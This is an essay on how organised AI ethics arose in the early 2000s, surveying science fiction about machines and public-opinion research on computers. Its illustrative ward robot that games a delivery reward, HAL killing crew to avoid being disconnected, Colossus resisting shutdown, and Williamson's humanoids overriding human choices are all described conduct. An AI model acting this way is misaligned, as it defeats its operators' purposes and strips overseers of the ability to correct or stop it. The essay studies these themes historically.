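# From Science Fiction to Research Institutes: How Organised AI Ethics Began in the Early 2000s

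## What does it mean to say that AI ethics became a movement?

AI ethics is the study of what people should do about artificial intelligence (AI) systems and how such systems should behave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* also asks what risks the systems involve and how people can control them. Philosophers, engineers and officials now work on these questions in university institutes, companies and government bodies. Fiction writers raised them from the nineteenth century onwards, a few scientists took them up after the Second World War, and small groups of researchers began to build organisations around them in the 2000s.

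In 1990, people who worried about thinking machines could turn to Isaac Asimov's novels, films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*, and a few papers by scientists, most of them decades old. An institute or a regular conference on the subject would have been hard to find. By 2006, they could write to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in the United States or the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) also had a technical committee on the ethics of robotics by then. *Roboethics* (Veruggio, 2010) traces the committee to a proposal at a 2004 symposium in Sanremo, Italy. In July 2006, the European Robotics Research Network (EURON, 2006) was circulating a "Roboethics Roadmap", a survey of the ethical problems that robots were likely to raise.

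In the usual account, stories made people afraid of machines that turn on their makers, a few scientists gave arguments for that fear, and institutions followed, so that by the end of the 2000s AI ethics was a movement. Two claims in this account need testing: that fiction shaped public concern, and that what emerged in those years should be called a movement.

The claim about fiction is causal, so the order of events alone cannot settle it. People may have feared machines because they expected to lose their jobs to them, and novelists may have picked up a fear that already existed. It is easier to show that scholars had fiction in mind. Harris (2022), in *The History of AI Rights Research*, searched 270 academic publications on the moral consideration of artificial beings and found the phrase "science fiction" in 37.4% of them and Asimov's name in 26.3%. But Harris did not check the hits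 by hand, a mention may be only a convenient example, and academic authors are a poor sample of the public. Better evidence would be a record of what ordinary people believed before and after they encountered the stories, or of the reasons they gave for their fears.

The claim about a movement depends on what the word means, and on which people it covers. Those people worked under several different names.

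### Five fields and a hospital robot

Imagining a robot that delivers medicines to patients on a hospital ward helps to distinguish the fields.

Computer ethics, the oldest of the fields, studies the moral questions that people's use of computers raises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer and Information Ethics* treats it, together with information ethics, as a branch of applied ethics. The name probably comes from a 1978 paper by the philosopher Deborah Johnson (Müller 2022, *The History of Digital Ethics*), although some historians credit another philosopher, Walter Maner. Müller regards the field as an established small discipline from about 1985, when Johnson published the first textbook and James Moor published the article "What is Computer Ethics?". *From computer ethics and the ethics of AI* (Stahl 2021) lists its standard topics at that time, including privacy, computer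 crime, the ownership of programs and responsibility for computer errors. Someone in this field would ask who may read the patient records that the ward robot stores.

Computer ethics and AI ethics have never been sharply distinct. Stahl notes that the editor of a 1985 journal issue on computer ethics thought the field's central problem was the replacement of humans by computers in tasks that require judgement. That would count today as a problem in AI ethics, and Stahl treats the difference between the two fields as a matter of degree.

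Roboethics is the ethics of the people who design, make and use robots. In *Roboethics*, their article on the birth of the field, Veruggio and Operto (2006) call it the ethics "inspiring the design, development and employment of Intelligent Machines". Gianmarco Veruggio, an Italian roboticist, launched the word at the 2004 Sanremo symposium, which he chaired. Roboethics holds people morally responsible, so if a hospital robot hands out the wrong pills, its makers or users are to blame. A typical question is whether a manufacturer should sell the robot to wards where no nurse will be watching it.

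Machine ethics is the attempt to build machines that follow moral principles in their own decisions. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on AI, most ethical issues concern AI systems as objects, meaning tools that humans make and use, whereas machine ethics concerns them as subjects, whose own conduct can be better or worse. For example, a robot that gives a patient medicine needs a rule for choosing whether to insist, go away or call a doctor if the patient refuses a dose. The science writer Mitchell Waldrop used the phrase "machine ethics" in *AI Magazine* in 1987, long before any organised work on the subject, with Asimov's fictional laws for robots as his model.

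The ward robot is too simple an example for Friendly AI, the American writer and researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for advanced AI whose design keeps its goals good for humans. He had in mind a machine that could improve its own program and might come to surpass human intelligence. A researcher in this field might ask what will keep the machine's goals good for humans after it has rewritten itself a thousand times.

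AI safety is work on preventing AI systems from causing serious unintended harm. The term is a later name for part of what began in the 2000s. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) trace its origin to Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Its scope is wider than Friendly AI's, because even a modest system can cause unintended harm. Suppose the designers reward the ward robot for each delivery, and it learns to leave pills beside sleeping patients. It meets its target but defeats the target's purpose. Researchers now call this failure reward hacking, and Roytburg and Miller count it among the five problems that made up an early technical agenda for the field.

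The same person could work in more than one of these fields, and some questions belong to several. Computer ethicists and roboethicists, for instance, both ask who is responsible for a robot's mistake. The fields differ most in where people look for the remedy. A roboethicist might want a code of conduct for engineers. A machine ethicist would want a moral principle that a program can apply, and Yudkowsky wanted a design for a mind that did not yet exist.

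### A name from a later time

People in the early 2000s rarely called these activities "AI ethics", though the evidence for this is indirect. *The Key Concepts of Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) maps the keywords that authors attached to papers on the subject. "Machine ethics" appears on 16 papers, "roboethics" on five and "AI ethics" on three. Only 37 of the 324 keywords appear on more than one paper, and authors used both "roboethics" and "robot ethics". The numbers are small and the survey extends well past the 2000s. Still, if so few authors had chosen the label "AI ethics" by 2018, it is unlikely to have been common in 2004.

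One reason may be the reputation of AI itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the term "AI" fell into disrepute between about 1975 and 1995, which researchers call the AI winter, and its meaning narrowed. Work on machine learning or language often went under other names, and broad use of the term returned only around 2010. A roboticist in 2004 had little reason to present his concerns as a branch of AI. Many robots also used no AI, since a typical industrial robot follows a fixed script and neither learns nor reasons.

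"AI ethics" also has a narrower meaning today. Many researchers use it for work on fairness, accountability and the present harms of AI systems, and contrast it with AI safety. The two groups work largely separately. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of the collaborations in their author network were between people on the same side. The umbrella sense covers both groups and the older fields. It is convenient for a historian, but it can easily suggest that the roboticists at Sanremo and the founders of the Singularity Institute thought of themselves as colleagues, which needs checking.

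### Five tests

Harris cited a 2005 theory of how intellectual movements arise, by the sociologists Scott Frickel and Neil Gross, but chose not to measure research on AI rights against its list of factors. A simpler standard is enough for a few small groups over ten years. Here, a movement means people who share a stated aim and have organisations, recurring meetings, dedicated money and recognition from outsiders. Each part of this definition can serve as a test.

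People have a shared aim when they state the same purpose and treat one another's work as a contribution to it. A literature can grow without a shared aim, so a count of publications cannot show that a movement exists. Harris found that academic interest in AI rights had grown substantially, but that the researchers often seemed unaware of colleagues with overlapping interests.

An organisation passes the test if it has a task, some members and a fair chance of continuing if its founder loses interest. A website with one author would not pass. Institutes and standing committees are the obvious candidates, but a committee may do little after it is set up, so its work matters more than its founding date.

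A movement needs recurring meetings, because a series shows that people came back after the first one. In computer ethics, the ETHICOMP conferences began in 1995 and another series, CEPE, in 1997, so a small academic field could meet this standard before 2000.

Dedicated money means a grant, a donation or a salary for the work itself. Without it, people have to fit the subject in around their paid jobs. Müller describes much of digital ethics this way until recently, with all but a few professors working at marginal institutions or pursuing the subject on the side. Funding also shows a commitment that a signature on a declaration does not, because the funder gives up other uses of the money.

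Recognition from outsiders is the hardest of the five to measure, because it depends on which outsiders are considered. Among mainstream AI researchers, it appears to have been limited. *On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research* (2018) counts words related to ethics in the titles of papers at six leading AI and robotics conferences from 1981 to 2017, and concludes that the community paid the subject relatively little attention. But titles are a crude measure, because a paper may discuss ethics without mentioning it in the title, and new subjects often start in workshops beside the main programme. Veruggio made his case in *The Birth of Roboethics* (2005) at such a workshop in Barcelona, during one of the robotics conferences in the survey, so a count of titles from the main programme would miss it. Governments, funders and newspapers are outsiders too, and they may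 take notice at quite different times from the researchers.

Computer ethics gives some idea of how demanding the tests are. By 2000 it had conference series, specialist journals and a place in many computer science degrees, which Müller points out created teaching jobs and demand for textbooks. But it had won very little recognition from governments. Stahl observes that its terminology never entered public policy, even though politicians took up topics such as privacy. Partial results like this are to be expected, so a plain yes or no will often be the wrong answer.

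The answer also depends on whether one applies the tests to each field or to all of them together. Roboethics could have had its own aim, committee and series of workshops even if AI ethics as a whole had no common aim. In that case, there would have been several small movements, or the beginnings of them, and it would be misleading to call AI ethics a single movement.

Some scholars date the formation of these fields to the mid-2010s, including Stahl, and Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026). *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities* (2021) puts the growth of robot ethics in the early 2000s.

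The main events up to the end of that decade are these:

- 1863: Samuel Butler publishes "Darwin among the Machines".
- 1921: Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* opens in Prague.
- 1942: Isaac Asimov states the Three Laws of Robotics in "Runaround".
- 1950: Norbert Wiener publishes *The Human Use of Human Beings*.
- 1965: I. J. Good describes an "intelligence explosion".
- 2000: Eliezer Yudkowsky and others found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.
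- 2004: The First International Symposium on Roboethics meets at Sanremo.
- 2005: Nick Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.
- 2005: The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) holds a symposium on machine ethics.
- 2006: EURON circulates its Roboethics Roadmap.
- 2009: An AAAI panel on the long-term future of AI meets at Asilomar, California.

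## What did stories about thinking machines warn of before 2000?

Some of the best-known stories about thinking machines from before 2000 warned of revolt, which is what people often remember about the older fiction. Others warned of machines that follow their instructions exactly, or of people who hand over a decision and then cannot take it back. The difference matters for any claim about the influence of fiction, because these dangers call for different remedies. A reader afraid of revolt might want weaker machines, while one afraid of literal obedience would want better instructions.

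### Machines that replace or overthrow people

In June 1863 the *Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed "Darwin among the Machines", a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, an Englishman who was farming sheep in the province. He applied the reasoning of Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, published four years earlier, to machinery. He described the lever as the ancestor of all machines and the engines of the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship, as its latest descendants, and noted that machines had developed much faster than any animal or plant. Butler argued that machines survive according to their usefulness to people, much as animals survive by natural selection, so people breed better machines without meaning to produce a rival.

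Butler predicted that humans would become the inferior race without being attacked. Power would pass to the machines gradually, as more people spent their lives tending them. Man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", and would probably live more comfortably than before. The machines would have good reason to be kind, since they would need people to feed them, repair them and build their successors. Even so, Butler ended by calling for "war to the death" against every machine, and added that if his readers thought this impossible, their servitude had already begun.

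It is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant his letter, which also claimed, without any sign of joking, that meat-eating had made the lower animals happier. His satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) grew out of the letter and, according to its preface, also used a second newspaper article that treated machines from a different point of view. The people of Erewhon, an imaginary country, have destroyed their machinery because a philosopher convinced them that it might evolve consciousness and enslave them. In the chapters on machines, he argues that the low consciousness of present machines is no guarantee about later ones, since a mollusc has little consciousness either. His case rests on machine consciousness, so KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, is wrong to claim in an article on machines in film that Butler barely touched on the subject.

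Robots violently overthrow humanity in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, which opened in Prague in 1921 and appeared in English in 1923. The play introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour. Čapek's robots are artificial people, made from a substance that behaves like living matter. Their designer, an engineer called young Rossum, leaves out everything that does not help with work, such as feeling happy or playing the piano, because he thinks the best worker is the cheapest one. Buyers order the robots by the thousand and later use them as soldiers. Helena Glory, the president of a Humanitarian League, wants the robots to be more like people, and a scientist at the factory secretly changes the formula for a few hundred of them. These robots lead a worldwide revolt. The robots kill everyone except Alquist, the company's builder, whom they spare because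 he is a worker. They cannot reproduce, and Alquist cannot make more of them because he does not know the formula.

The revolt in *R.U.R.* follows from the demand for cheap labour, the decision to arm the robots and a well-meant reform, not from a technical fault. Čapek thought that critics paid too much attention to the robots. After George Bernard Shaw, G. K. Chesterton and others discussed the play publicly in London, he replied that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots", according to Seton Hill University's page on the play. A revolt by cheap workers also had an obvious political meaning four years after the Russian Revolution. The play is therefore weak evidence that Čapek feared machines, whatever his audiences took from it.

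Later filmmakers dropped the idea that machines would need people's goodwill. In *The Terminator* (1984) and its sequels, a defence network called Skynet becomes conscious and starts a nuclear war, and its machines then hunt the survivors. KQED puts the death toll in the series at three billion. *The Matrix* (1999) is closer to Butler, although he thought people would escape the fate of sheep because machines could not eat them. The film's machines keep people as a source of power and occupy their minds with a simulated world.

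### Machines that follow their rules

Isaac Asimov's robots rarely rebel. All three of his Three Laws of Robotics appear together for the first time in Asimov's "Runaround" (1942), where the makers have built them into every robot's brain. In slightly shortened form, they are:

1. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey human orders, except where they conflict with the First Law.
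3. A robot must protect itself, except where this conflicts with the First or Second Law.

The story takes place on Mercury in 2015. Two engineers, Gregory Powell and Mike Donovan, have come to inspect an abandoned mining station, and the bank of photocells that protects them from the sun is failing. They need selenium to repair it, so Donovan sends Speedy, a new and very expensive robot, to a selenium pool seventeen miles away. Five hours later Speedy has not returned, and Donovan's tracking shows it running in circles around the pool. When the engineers get close enough to call it, it answers with scraps of Gilbert and Sullivan and runs off.

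Powell works out the cause from the way the Laws operate. Each Law is a "potential" in the robot's brain, which pushes the robot's behaviour with greater or lesser force. The Second Law, obedience, normally pushes harder than the Third, self-protection, so a robot will walk into danger if someone tells it to. But the manufacturer strengthened the Third Law in Speedy's model, because the robot costs as much as a battleship, and Donovan gave his order casually, so the Second Law is pushing weakly. Volcanic carbon monoxide near the pool corrodes iron, and the danger increases as Speedy approaches.

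Asimov gives no equation, but the mechanism can be written as one. Let O be the force of the order, which is the same everywhere, and let D(r) be the force of self-protection at a distance r from the pool, which grows as r shrinks. Speedy advances when O is greater than D(r), retreats when it is smaller, and settles at the distance where D(r) = O. The two forces balance at every point at that distance, so Speedy can keep circling the pool forever. If Donovan had given the order urgently enough, O would have exceeded D(r) all the way to the pool, and Speedy would have fetched the selenium.

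Donovan cannot increase O, since Speedy is no longer taking orders, so he tries to increase D(r). He and Powell have two older robots throw jars of oxalic acid behind Speedy. The acid breaks down in the heat and gives off more carbon monoxide, which drives Speedy towards the men. But the gas drifts away and Speedy returns to its old path. Powell realises that they have only moved the point of balance, and that seven tons of acid would do no better. Only the First Law is left to use, so he walks out into the sunlight until he is too far from shelter to get back alone, and calls for help. The First Law outweighs the other two, and Speedy carries him to safety. Donovan then sends Speedy to a different pool, with orders to get the selenium at all costs, and it returns in 42 minutes.

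As written, the Laws are a strict ranking, and a robot that followed it would have gone straight into the gas. Speedy failed because its makers had instead given each Law a numerical weight and then adjusted one of the weights for a sensible commercial reason. Donovan's casual order was also reasonable. Neither choice would have caused trouble without the other, but nobody had tested them together.

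Asimov needed his Laws of Robotics to fail. Kanta Dihal, who studied stories about AI at Cambridge, calls the Laws a storytelling device in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, and points out that if they worked perfectly "there would be no story". EBSCO's guide to Asimov's collection *I, Robot* summarises "Reason", in which a robot built to direct an energy beam refuses to believe that humans, whom it considers inferior, could have created it. In "Liar!", a mind-reading robot counts hurt feelings as harm, so it tells people whatever they want to hear. The engineers usually find the fault in the end. Readers could conclude either that simple rules are unsafe or that competent people can repair them. The same disagreement returned when researchers considered the Laws as a technical proposal.

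A smaller incident in "Runaround" points to a worse problem. When Powell is in danger, the old robot he rode out on also heads toward him. It keeps coming when he orders it to stop, because saving him takes priority over obeying him.

Jack Williamson built a whole story on that priority. "With Folded Hands" appeared in *Astounding Science Fiction* in July 1947. Its main character, Underhill, sells clumsy household androids in a small town. One day he finds a new shop staffed by "humanoids", graceful black robots whose motto is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". One of them tells him that they have already eliminated human unhappiness on many other planets, and that it is time to discuss closing his business. At this stage the humanoids are a commercial threat, much like the cheap workers in *R.U.R.*

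The humanoids do more harm by protecting people than by competing with them. Almost anything a person does carries some risk, so the humanoids forbid whatever is dangerous, exciting or new, according to the Kirkus Reviews notice of *The Humanoids*, a volume that includes the story. The story's title refers to how little this leaves people to do. The humanoids perform brain surgery on people who resent this, and the patients lose both the wish to resist and any memory of resisting, according to Troynovant's *Perfect Servants*, a review that compares Williamson's robots with Asimov's.

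Troynovant's reviewer finds the same basic rules in the humanoids' motto and the Three Laws. The resemblance is closest in the part of the First Law that forbids a robot to let someone come to harm through inaction. Wikipedia's article *Three Laws of Robotics* traces that clause to a satirical poem by Arthur Hugh Clough, who wrote that one need not strive "officiously to keep alive". In "Runaround", the duty to prevent harm applies to a man about to die of heat. Williamson's officious humanoids apply it to every risk, at all times and by any means. An engineer would find no fault in them, because they are doing what their motto requires.

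Williamson wrote *With Folded Hands* in the aftermath of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, with atomic weapons in mind rather than thinking machines. Wikipedia's article on the story quotes his concern that well-intended inventions might have "disastrous consequences in the long run".

### Machines that keep command

In August 1961 the *Ithaca Journal*, a local newspaper in New York State, reassured readers who feared that machines might take over by reminding them that "one can always pull out the plug". In two well-known stories of the later 1960s, pulling the plug is difficult or impossible.

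In Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), a computer called HAL runs a spacecraft on its way to Jupiter. HAL reports a fault in the ship's antenna, but the two astronauts on duty find nothing wrong and agree to disconnect HAL if it proves to be mistaken. HAL learns of the plan by reading their lips through a window. It kills one of them while he is outside the ship, kills three crew members in hibernation, and refuses to let the other astronaut, David Bowman, back in. Bowman forces his way through an airlock and shuts HAL down one module at a time, but only after it has killed four people.

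The film leaves HAL's motives fairly unclear. Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same year explains that HAL had orders to hide the mission's true purpose from Bowman and his colleague, which conflicted with its basic task of giving accurate information. On this explanation, HAL is more like Speedy than Skynet. Its superiors put it in control of the air supply while giving it instructions it could not reconcile.

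D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) became the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* in 1970. In the story, the American government gives a computer full control of its nuclear weapons, expecting it to react faster than people and without emotion. The designer, Charles Forbin, makes the computer impossible to tamper with or switch off, so that no enemy can disable it. Colossus detects a similar Soviet machine and demands a connection. When the two governments cut the connection, the computers launch missiles until the governments restore it. Colossus finally announces that it will rule the world and promises an end to war.

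In Jones's story, the Americans build Colossus to prevent war, then lose control of it because the defences that keep out an enemy also keep out its owners. KQED counts Colossus among the film computers that wanted to take over the world, which is accurate but incomplete, because Colossus can still claim to be preventing war. Jones imagined this mistake at the scale of a government. Two years later, Clarke and Kubrick's *2001* reached the cinemas with the same mistake, putting HAL in charge of five people.

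This group overlaps with the stories of overthrow. Skynet, in *The Terminator*, rebels, but it can start a war only because people have given it a defence system that needs no human input. Viewers who focus on the killer robots may miss that decision. *WarGames* (1983) has a similar military computer.

### A survey from 1962

A few famous titles cannot show what most stories were about. For that, it helps to have a contemporary who read widely. Marcia Ascher, who taught mathematics and physics at Ithaca College, surveyed fiction about computers for the December 1962 issue of the trade magazine *Computers and Automation*. In *Fictional Computers and Their Themes* (Ascher 1962) she sorted the stories under these headings, among others:

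| Ascher's theme | One of her examples | What happens in it |
|---|---|---|
| Domination of man by machines | Edmond Hamilton, "The Metal Giants" (1926) | An artificial brain builds giants to conquer the world |
| Destruction of man by machines | J. Anthony Laguna, "The Predicting Machine" (1959) | A computer reports that humans will be extinct by 2200 |
| Creativity | Isaac Asimov, "The Feeling of Power" (1958) | People have forgotten how to do arithmetic themselves |
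| Social responsibility | Arthur C. Clarke, "The Pacifist" (1957) | A designer makes a computer answer military problems with insults |
| Literal fulfilment | Anton Lee Baker, "They've Been Working on ..." (1958) | A missing detail in a program throws a railway into confusion |
| Elections | Isaac Asimov, "Franchise" (1955) | A computer works out an election result from one voter |
| Guide, philosopher and friend | Mel Carlson, "The Ultimate Copy" (1957) | A computer writes cigarette advertisements that end in riots |
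| Government | Robert W. Wells, "Alicia Marches on Washington" (1961) | A taxpayer discovers that a computer runs the tax office |

Ascher treated domination by machines as an early theme, and wrote that it "no longer seems to be a major theme". Her bibliography supports this. By her descriptions, only three of its 28 works of fiction are about machines that turn on people: *Erewhon*, "The Metal Giants" and Ambrose Bierce's "Moxon's Master", a story of the 1890s in which a chess-playing machine loses a game and strangles its maker. The latest of the three dates from 1926, before electronic computers existed. *Erewhon* is a doubtful case, since its people destroy the machines before the machines turn on anyone.

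The stories she listed under destruction are not about revolt either. Laguna's computer only reports the extinction. In George R. Price's allegory "The Maker of Computing Machines" (1957), the Maker gives a series of computers the ability to pursue goals by indirect means. They invent terrible weapons and are about to destroy themselves, and he realises that the next series will need benevolence as a goal. This is close to the idea behind Friendly AI, although Price's computers seem to stand for human beings.

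Ascher found more stories about human responsibility, including responsibility for creative work. In Fritz Leiber's *The Silver Eggheads* (1961), human authors rebel and smash the "wordmills" that have been producing all fiction, then discover that they can no longer write. Jonathan Swift had already mocked machine-made books in *Gulliver's Travels* (1726), with an engine meant to let the most ignorant person write on philosophy or law. In *Computers in Fiction*, Franklin (2000) treats this engine as the best starting point for a history of the subject. In these stories, as in Butler's letter, people lose something by depending on machines, whether or not the machines have desires.

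Ascher also held people responsible for literal fulfilment, since they must take care with their instructions when computers interpret them literally. Her second example is "Dumb Waiter" (1952) by Walter M. Miller, in which a computer system still runs the routine services of a city whose inhabitants left during a war, and interferes with their return three years later. Ascher expected wrong instructions to cause less difficulty than people misunderstanding a problem or overlooking part of it when they analysed it, above all where the problem involved human psychology.

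Her survey covered computers and largely left out robots, an important limit that she pointed out herself. Computers in fiction usually cannot move about, and she recognised that robots also descended from the older intelligent machines. A survey that excludes them is bound to find fewer revolts. She doubted that robots would have changed the picture much, and quoted the anthologist Groff Conklin, who believed that Asimov's Laws had helped to establish the robot as a servant that does not rebel. Conklin knew the field well, but he was giving his impression as an editor and offered no count.

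The choice of stories may matter too. Half of the 28 came from *Astounding Science Fiction* or from *Computers and Automation* itself, whose readers were enthusiasts and computer professionals. Ascher acknowledged that her list was incomplete, and it lacks, for example, Philip K. Dick's novel *Vulcan's Hammer* (1960), which a chronology at Aberystwyth University describes as being about the development of computer consciousness. The list also gives a story in a specialist magazine the same weight as one that reached a mass audience. Ascher guessed that "Alicia Marches on Washington" had the most readers of any story on her list, because it appeared in the *Saturday Evening Post*, and she disliked its portrayal of a fiendish computer.

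Within those limits, her evidence counts against the belief that the fiction was mostly about revolt, at least for the magazine stories about computers that she read from the 1940s and 1950s. It is less clear whether robot stories were mostly about revolt. The fiction may also have changed after 1962. In 1964 Clarke published "Dial F for Frankenstein", in which the world's telephone network comes alive, and the SF Encyclopedia treats it as one of many stories about computers that become self-aware. HAL, Colossus and Skynet followed, and someone who knew the subject only from the cinema would have had good reason to think it was about machines seizing power.

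### What the stories seldom covered

Sarah Dillon, one of Dihal's colleagues on the Cambridge project, praises science fiction much more strongly than Ascher does. She maintains in *From Homer to HAL* that it has already explored all the questions people now raise about AI. Biased decisions are a good test of this claim, because much of present-day AI ethics concerns systems that treat some groups worse than others, for example in lending or policing. If earlier writers had foreseen this problem, it should appear in Ascher's examples of computers in elections and government.

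In Asimov's "Franchise", a computer called Multivac asks a single voter questions and calculates the result for the whole country. Everyone else loses the vote equally, and Ascher mentions no suggestion that Multivac favours one party or class. Michael Shaara's "2066: Election Day" (1956) is more relevant because its computer judges people. Anyone may take its tests, and it chooses the best-qualified candidate as president, using admirable criteria that include honesty and a desire for peace. The trouble is that a few men know exactly how it works and can trick it into choosing the person they want.

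The heroine of "Alicia Marches on Washington" tries to return $86.16 that the tax office sent her by mistake, but the computer in charge replies that it does not make mistakes. In Poul Anderson's "Sam Hall" (1953), a totalitarian government relies on a computer to stay in power, and its chief programmer starts a revolution by inserting records of an imaginary rebel. In Edd Doerr's "Cybernetic Scheduler" (1958), a computer throws a whole college into chaos by advising students on what to study and lecturers on what to teach.

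These writers thought about official error, manipulation, tyranny and the lack of anyone to appeal to, all of which are still problems in AI ethics. But none of the examples, as Ascher describes them, is about a biased decision. Her summaries are often only a sentence or two long, so a story may contain more than she mentioned. Gordon R. Dickson's "Computers Don't Argue", published in 1965, too late for her to include, fits the same pattern. A customer's dispute with a book club passes from one computerised office to another until a court condemns him to death, all because of a clerical error that could have happened to anyone.

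One likely reason is that writers took a machine's impartiality for granted. Shaara's computer has no favourites, and Williamson's humanoids are frightening partly because they treat everyone alike. The writers' own position may also have mattered. Beth Singler, another member of the Cambridge project, observes that young white men have written most stories about AI, largely for readers like themselves. Such writers had less reason to imagine a machine that sorted people by race or sex. Dillon's claim is therefore too strong, at least for the stories in Ascher's survey.

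Ascher's own comments came closer to the problem than the stories she described. People were already saying that computers would only gather and analyse information and leave the decision to a human being. She thought this was a poor safeguard because the programmers chose the questions and decided which information was relevant, which largely settled the matter before anyone saw the output. She also doubted that equations could adequately represent human behaviour, or that numbers could adequately represent the value of human lives. She feared that decisions based on them would override the individual, but she did not ask whether this would happen to some people more often than others.

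## Did fiction shape what the public feared?

By 1963 researchers were asking ordinary people what they thought of computers. Several surveys from the next twenty years are useful for comparing people's fears with science fiction stories, but much less useful for finding out where those fears came from.

### What people told researchers

Robert Lee surveyed Americans about computers in 1963 and published the results in 1970. He found two views of the computer, one as a useful instrument and the other as an "awesome thinking machine". Holding one view did not predict holding or rejecting the other, so a person could welcome computers in business and still find them uncanny. *Social Correlates of Public Attitudes Toward New Communication Technologies* (Reese, Shoemaker and Danielson, 1987) cites Lee's survey as a sign that the public has never held a single view of technology.

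Lee's respondents answered five years before HAL reached cinemas and 21 years before Skynet did, so neither can have given them the idea of an awesome machine. Older fiction might have, but Ascher's survey of magazine stories, a year earlier, had found very few computers that turned on people. Newspapers had been calling computers "electronic brains" since the 1940s, and that phrase is at least as likely a source.

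La Porte and Metlay (1973), in *They watch and wonder*, asked about technology more broadly. In July 1972, interviewers asked a random sample of 980 adults in California whether each of five existing technologies had made life better or worse. For automated factories, 64% said better and 19% said worse. For the atomic bomb, 46% said worse. The interviewers also described twelve technologies that might come into wide use. Only one was about computers, a data bank in which officials and businesses could look up information about the public.

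In the spring of 1974 the researchers went back to 472 of the same people and added a new sample of 316. This time they asked about computers directly. *Public attitudes toward present and future technologies* (La Porte and Metlay, 1974) reports that 73% of the new sample thought computers had made life better and about 15% thought they had made it worse. Respondents were also asked whether more technology would help with ten social problems. The privacy of personal records was the only one where more of them expected harm (42%) than improvement (32%). On jobs, 49% expected technology to help and 24% expected it to make things worse.

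The magazine *Creative Computing* ran its own survey between February and July 1975. *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (Ahl, 1976) reports answers from 843 people in the United States and Germany to 17 questions. A third of them had training or experience in computing, a far higher share than in the general population, so the percentages are a poor guide to public opinion. About 85% agreed that computers would improve education. But 92% of adults agreed that nobody could escape the influence of computers, and 46% of all respondents thought computer polls and predictions affected the outcome of elections.

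In 1971 *Time* magazine and a federation of American computing societies had asked some of the same questions, and 54% of adults agreed that computers dehumanise society by treating everyone as a number. By 1975 the figure was 37%, according to *Creative Computing*, though the difference between the samples may explain part of the fall. Young people were gloomier than adults in the 1975 survey: 40% thought computers dehumanising, and 23% doubted that computers would create as many jobs as they removed, compared with 13% of adults.

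An Australian survey published in 1983 gives a darker picture. Its respondents worried about losing their jobs to computers, being dehumanised, and how much control computers could have over their lives. The worry about control is the closest any survey after Lee's comes to the stories of machines that refuse to give up power, but it could also cover something like a bank's computer refusing a loan.

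Between February and May 1984, a few months before *The Terminator* came out, Reese and colleagues interviewed 1,076 Texans by telephone about new communication technologies. Of those interviewed, 52% thought the government would be able to use these technologies to invade people's privacy. This question was about how a government might use technology, and the researchers did not ask about machines with aims of their own.

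None of these surveys seems to have measured how much fiction people read or watched. Ahl's questions covered the effect of computers on the quality of life, the threat they posed, their role, and how well people understood them. La Porte and Metlay compared their respondents by income, education, race, sex and politics, but not by the films they watched. Neither the published summary of the Australian survey nor later descriptions of Lee's mention a question about fiction. The surveys show that some people had fears resembling those in the stories, but they cannot show that the stories caused them.

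Also, only some of the public's fears resembled those in fiction. Fear for jobs recalls *R.U.R.*, and the complaint about being treated as a number recalls "Computers Don't Argue", but people had their own reasons for both. Ahl suspected that the adults who objected to computerised credit records had already had trouble with them, or knew someone who had. La Porte and Metlay found that 30% of the poorest Californians thought the five technologies, taken together, had made life worse, compared with 13% of the richest. The figure was 40% among self-described strong liberals and 14% among strong conservatives. These gaps are easier to explain by people's politics and what they had gained or lost from technology than by the films of the time.

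The researchers' choice of questions limits this argument. Interviewers asked only about data banks and appliances, so people who feared a machine uprising could not have said so. Fiction did influence how at least one of the researchers presented the subject. Ahl opened his article by asking whether people saw the computer as "Monster or savior? Slave or dictator?", but he did not put those words to his respondents.

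### Why a correlation is not enough

In 2015 Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Austin Lee surveyed 1,541 American adults and found that people who watched more science fiction were more afraid of autonomous robots and AI. The relationship was moderate and held after they controlled for demographic differences. Pintér (2026) describes this survey and many others in *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása*, a Hungarian review of research on the social effects of robots and AI in science fiction.

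The films may have frightened people, but the same correlation would appear if people who were already uneasy about machines were drawn to films about them (reverse causation). It would also appear if something else, such as a habit of worrying about the future, led people both to watch the films and to fear the robots. A survey taken at one time cannot separate these possibilities, however large it is.

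Someone explaining a worry about automated weapons will probably choose an example that the listener knows, such as *The Terminator*. The reference shows that the film was easy to remember, but not that the person would have been calm without it. Emma Hughes and Jenny Kitzinger studied how people use such references in 20 British focus groups and 45 follow-up interviews about genetically modified crops, stem cells and nanotechnology. Participants often brought up science fiction, but many did so as a joke, a criticism or a quick way of making a point. *Popular culture and genetics; friend, foe or something more complex?* describes similar findings from other research, in which audiences used fiction selectively and knew that it was fiction.

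Kitzinger later argued that scientists use science fiction as an alibi. If people are afraid only because of films, experts need not answer their objections. This is a good reason to be suspicious when a scientist blames films for public concern, but it does not prove that films had no effect.

### Later tests

Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022), in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, surveyed 1,222 Americans in spring 2020 about where they got information about AI, whether entertainment portrayed it realistically, and what AI could do. People who said they got information from entertainment were no more likely than others to believe AI could take over the world. This result depends on people knowing where their ideas come from, and most respondents named more than one source.

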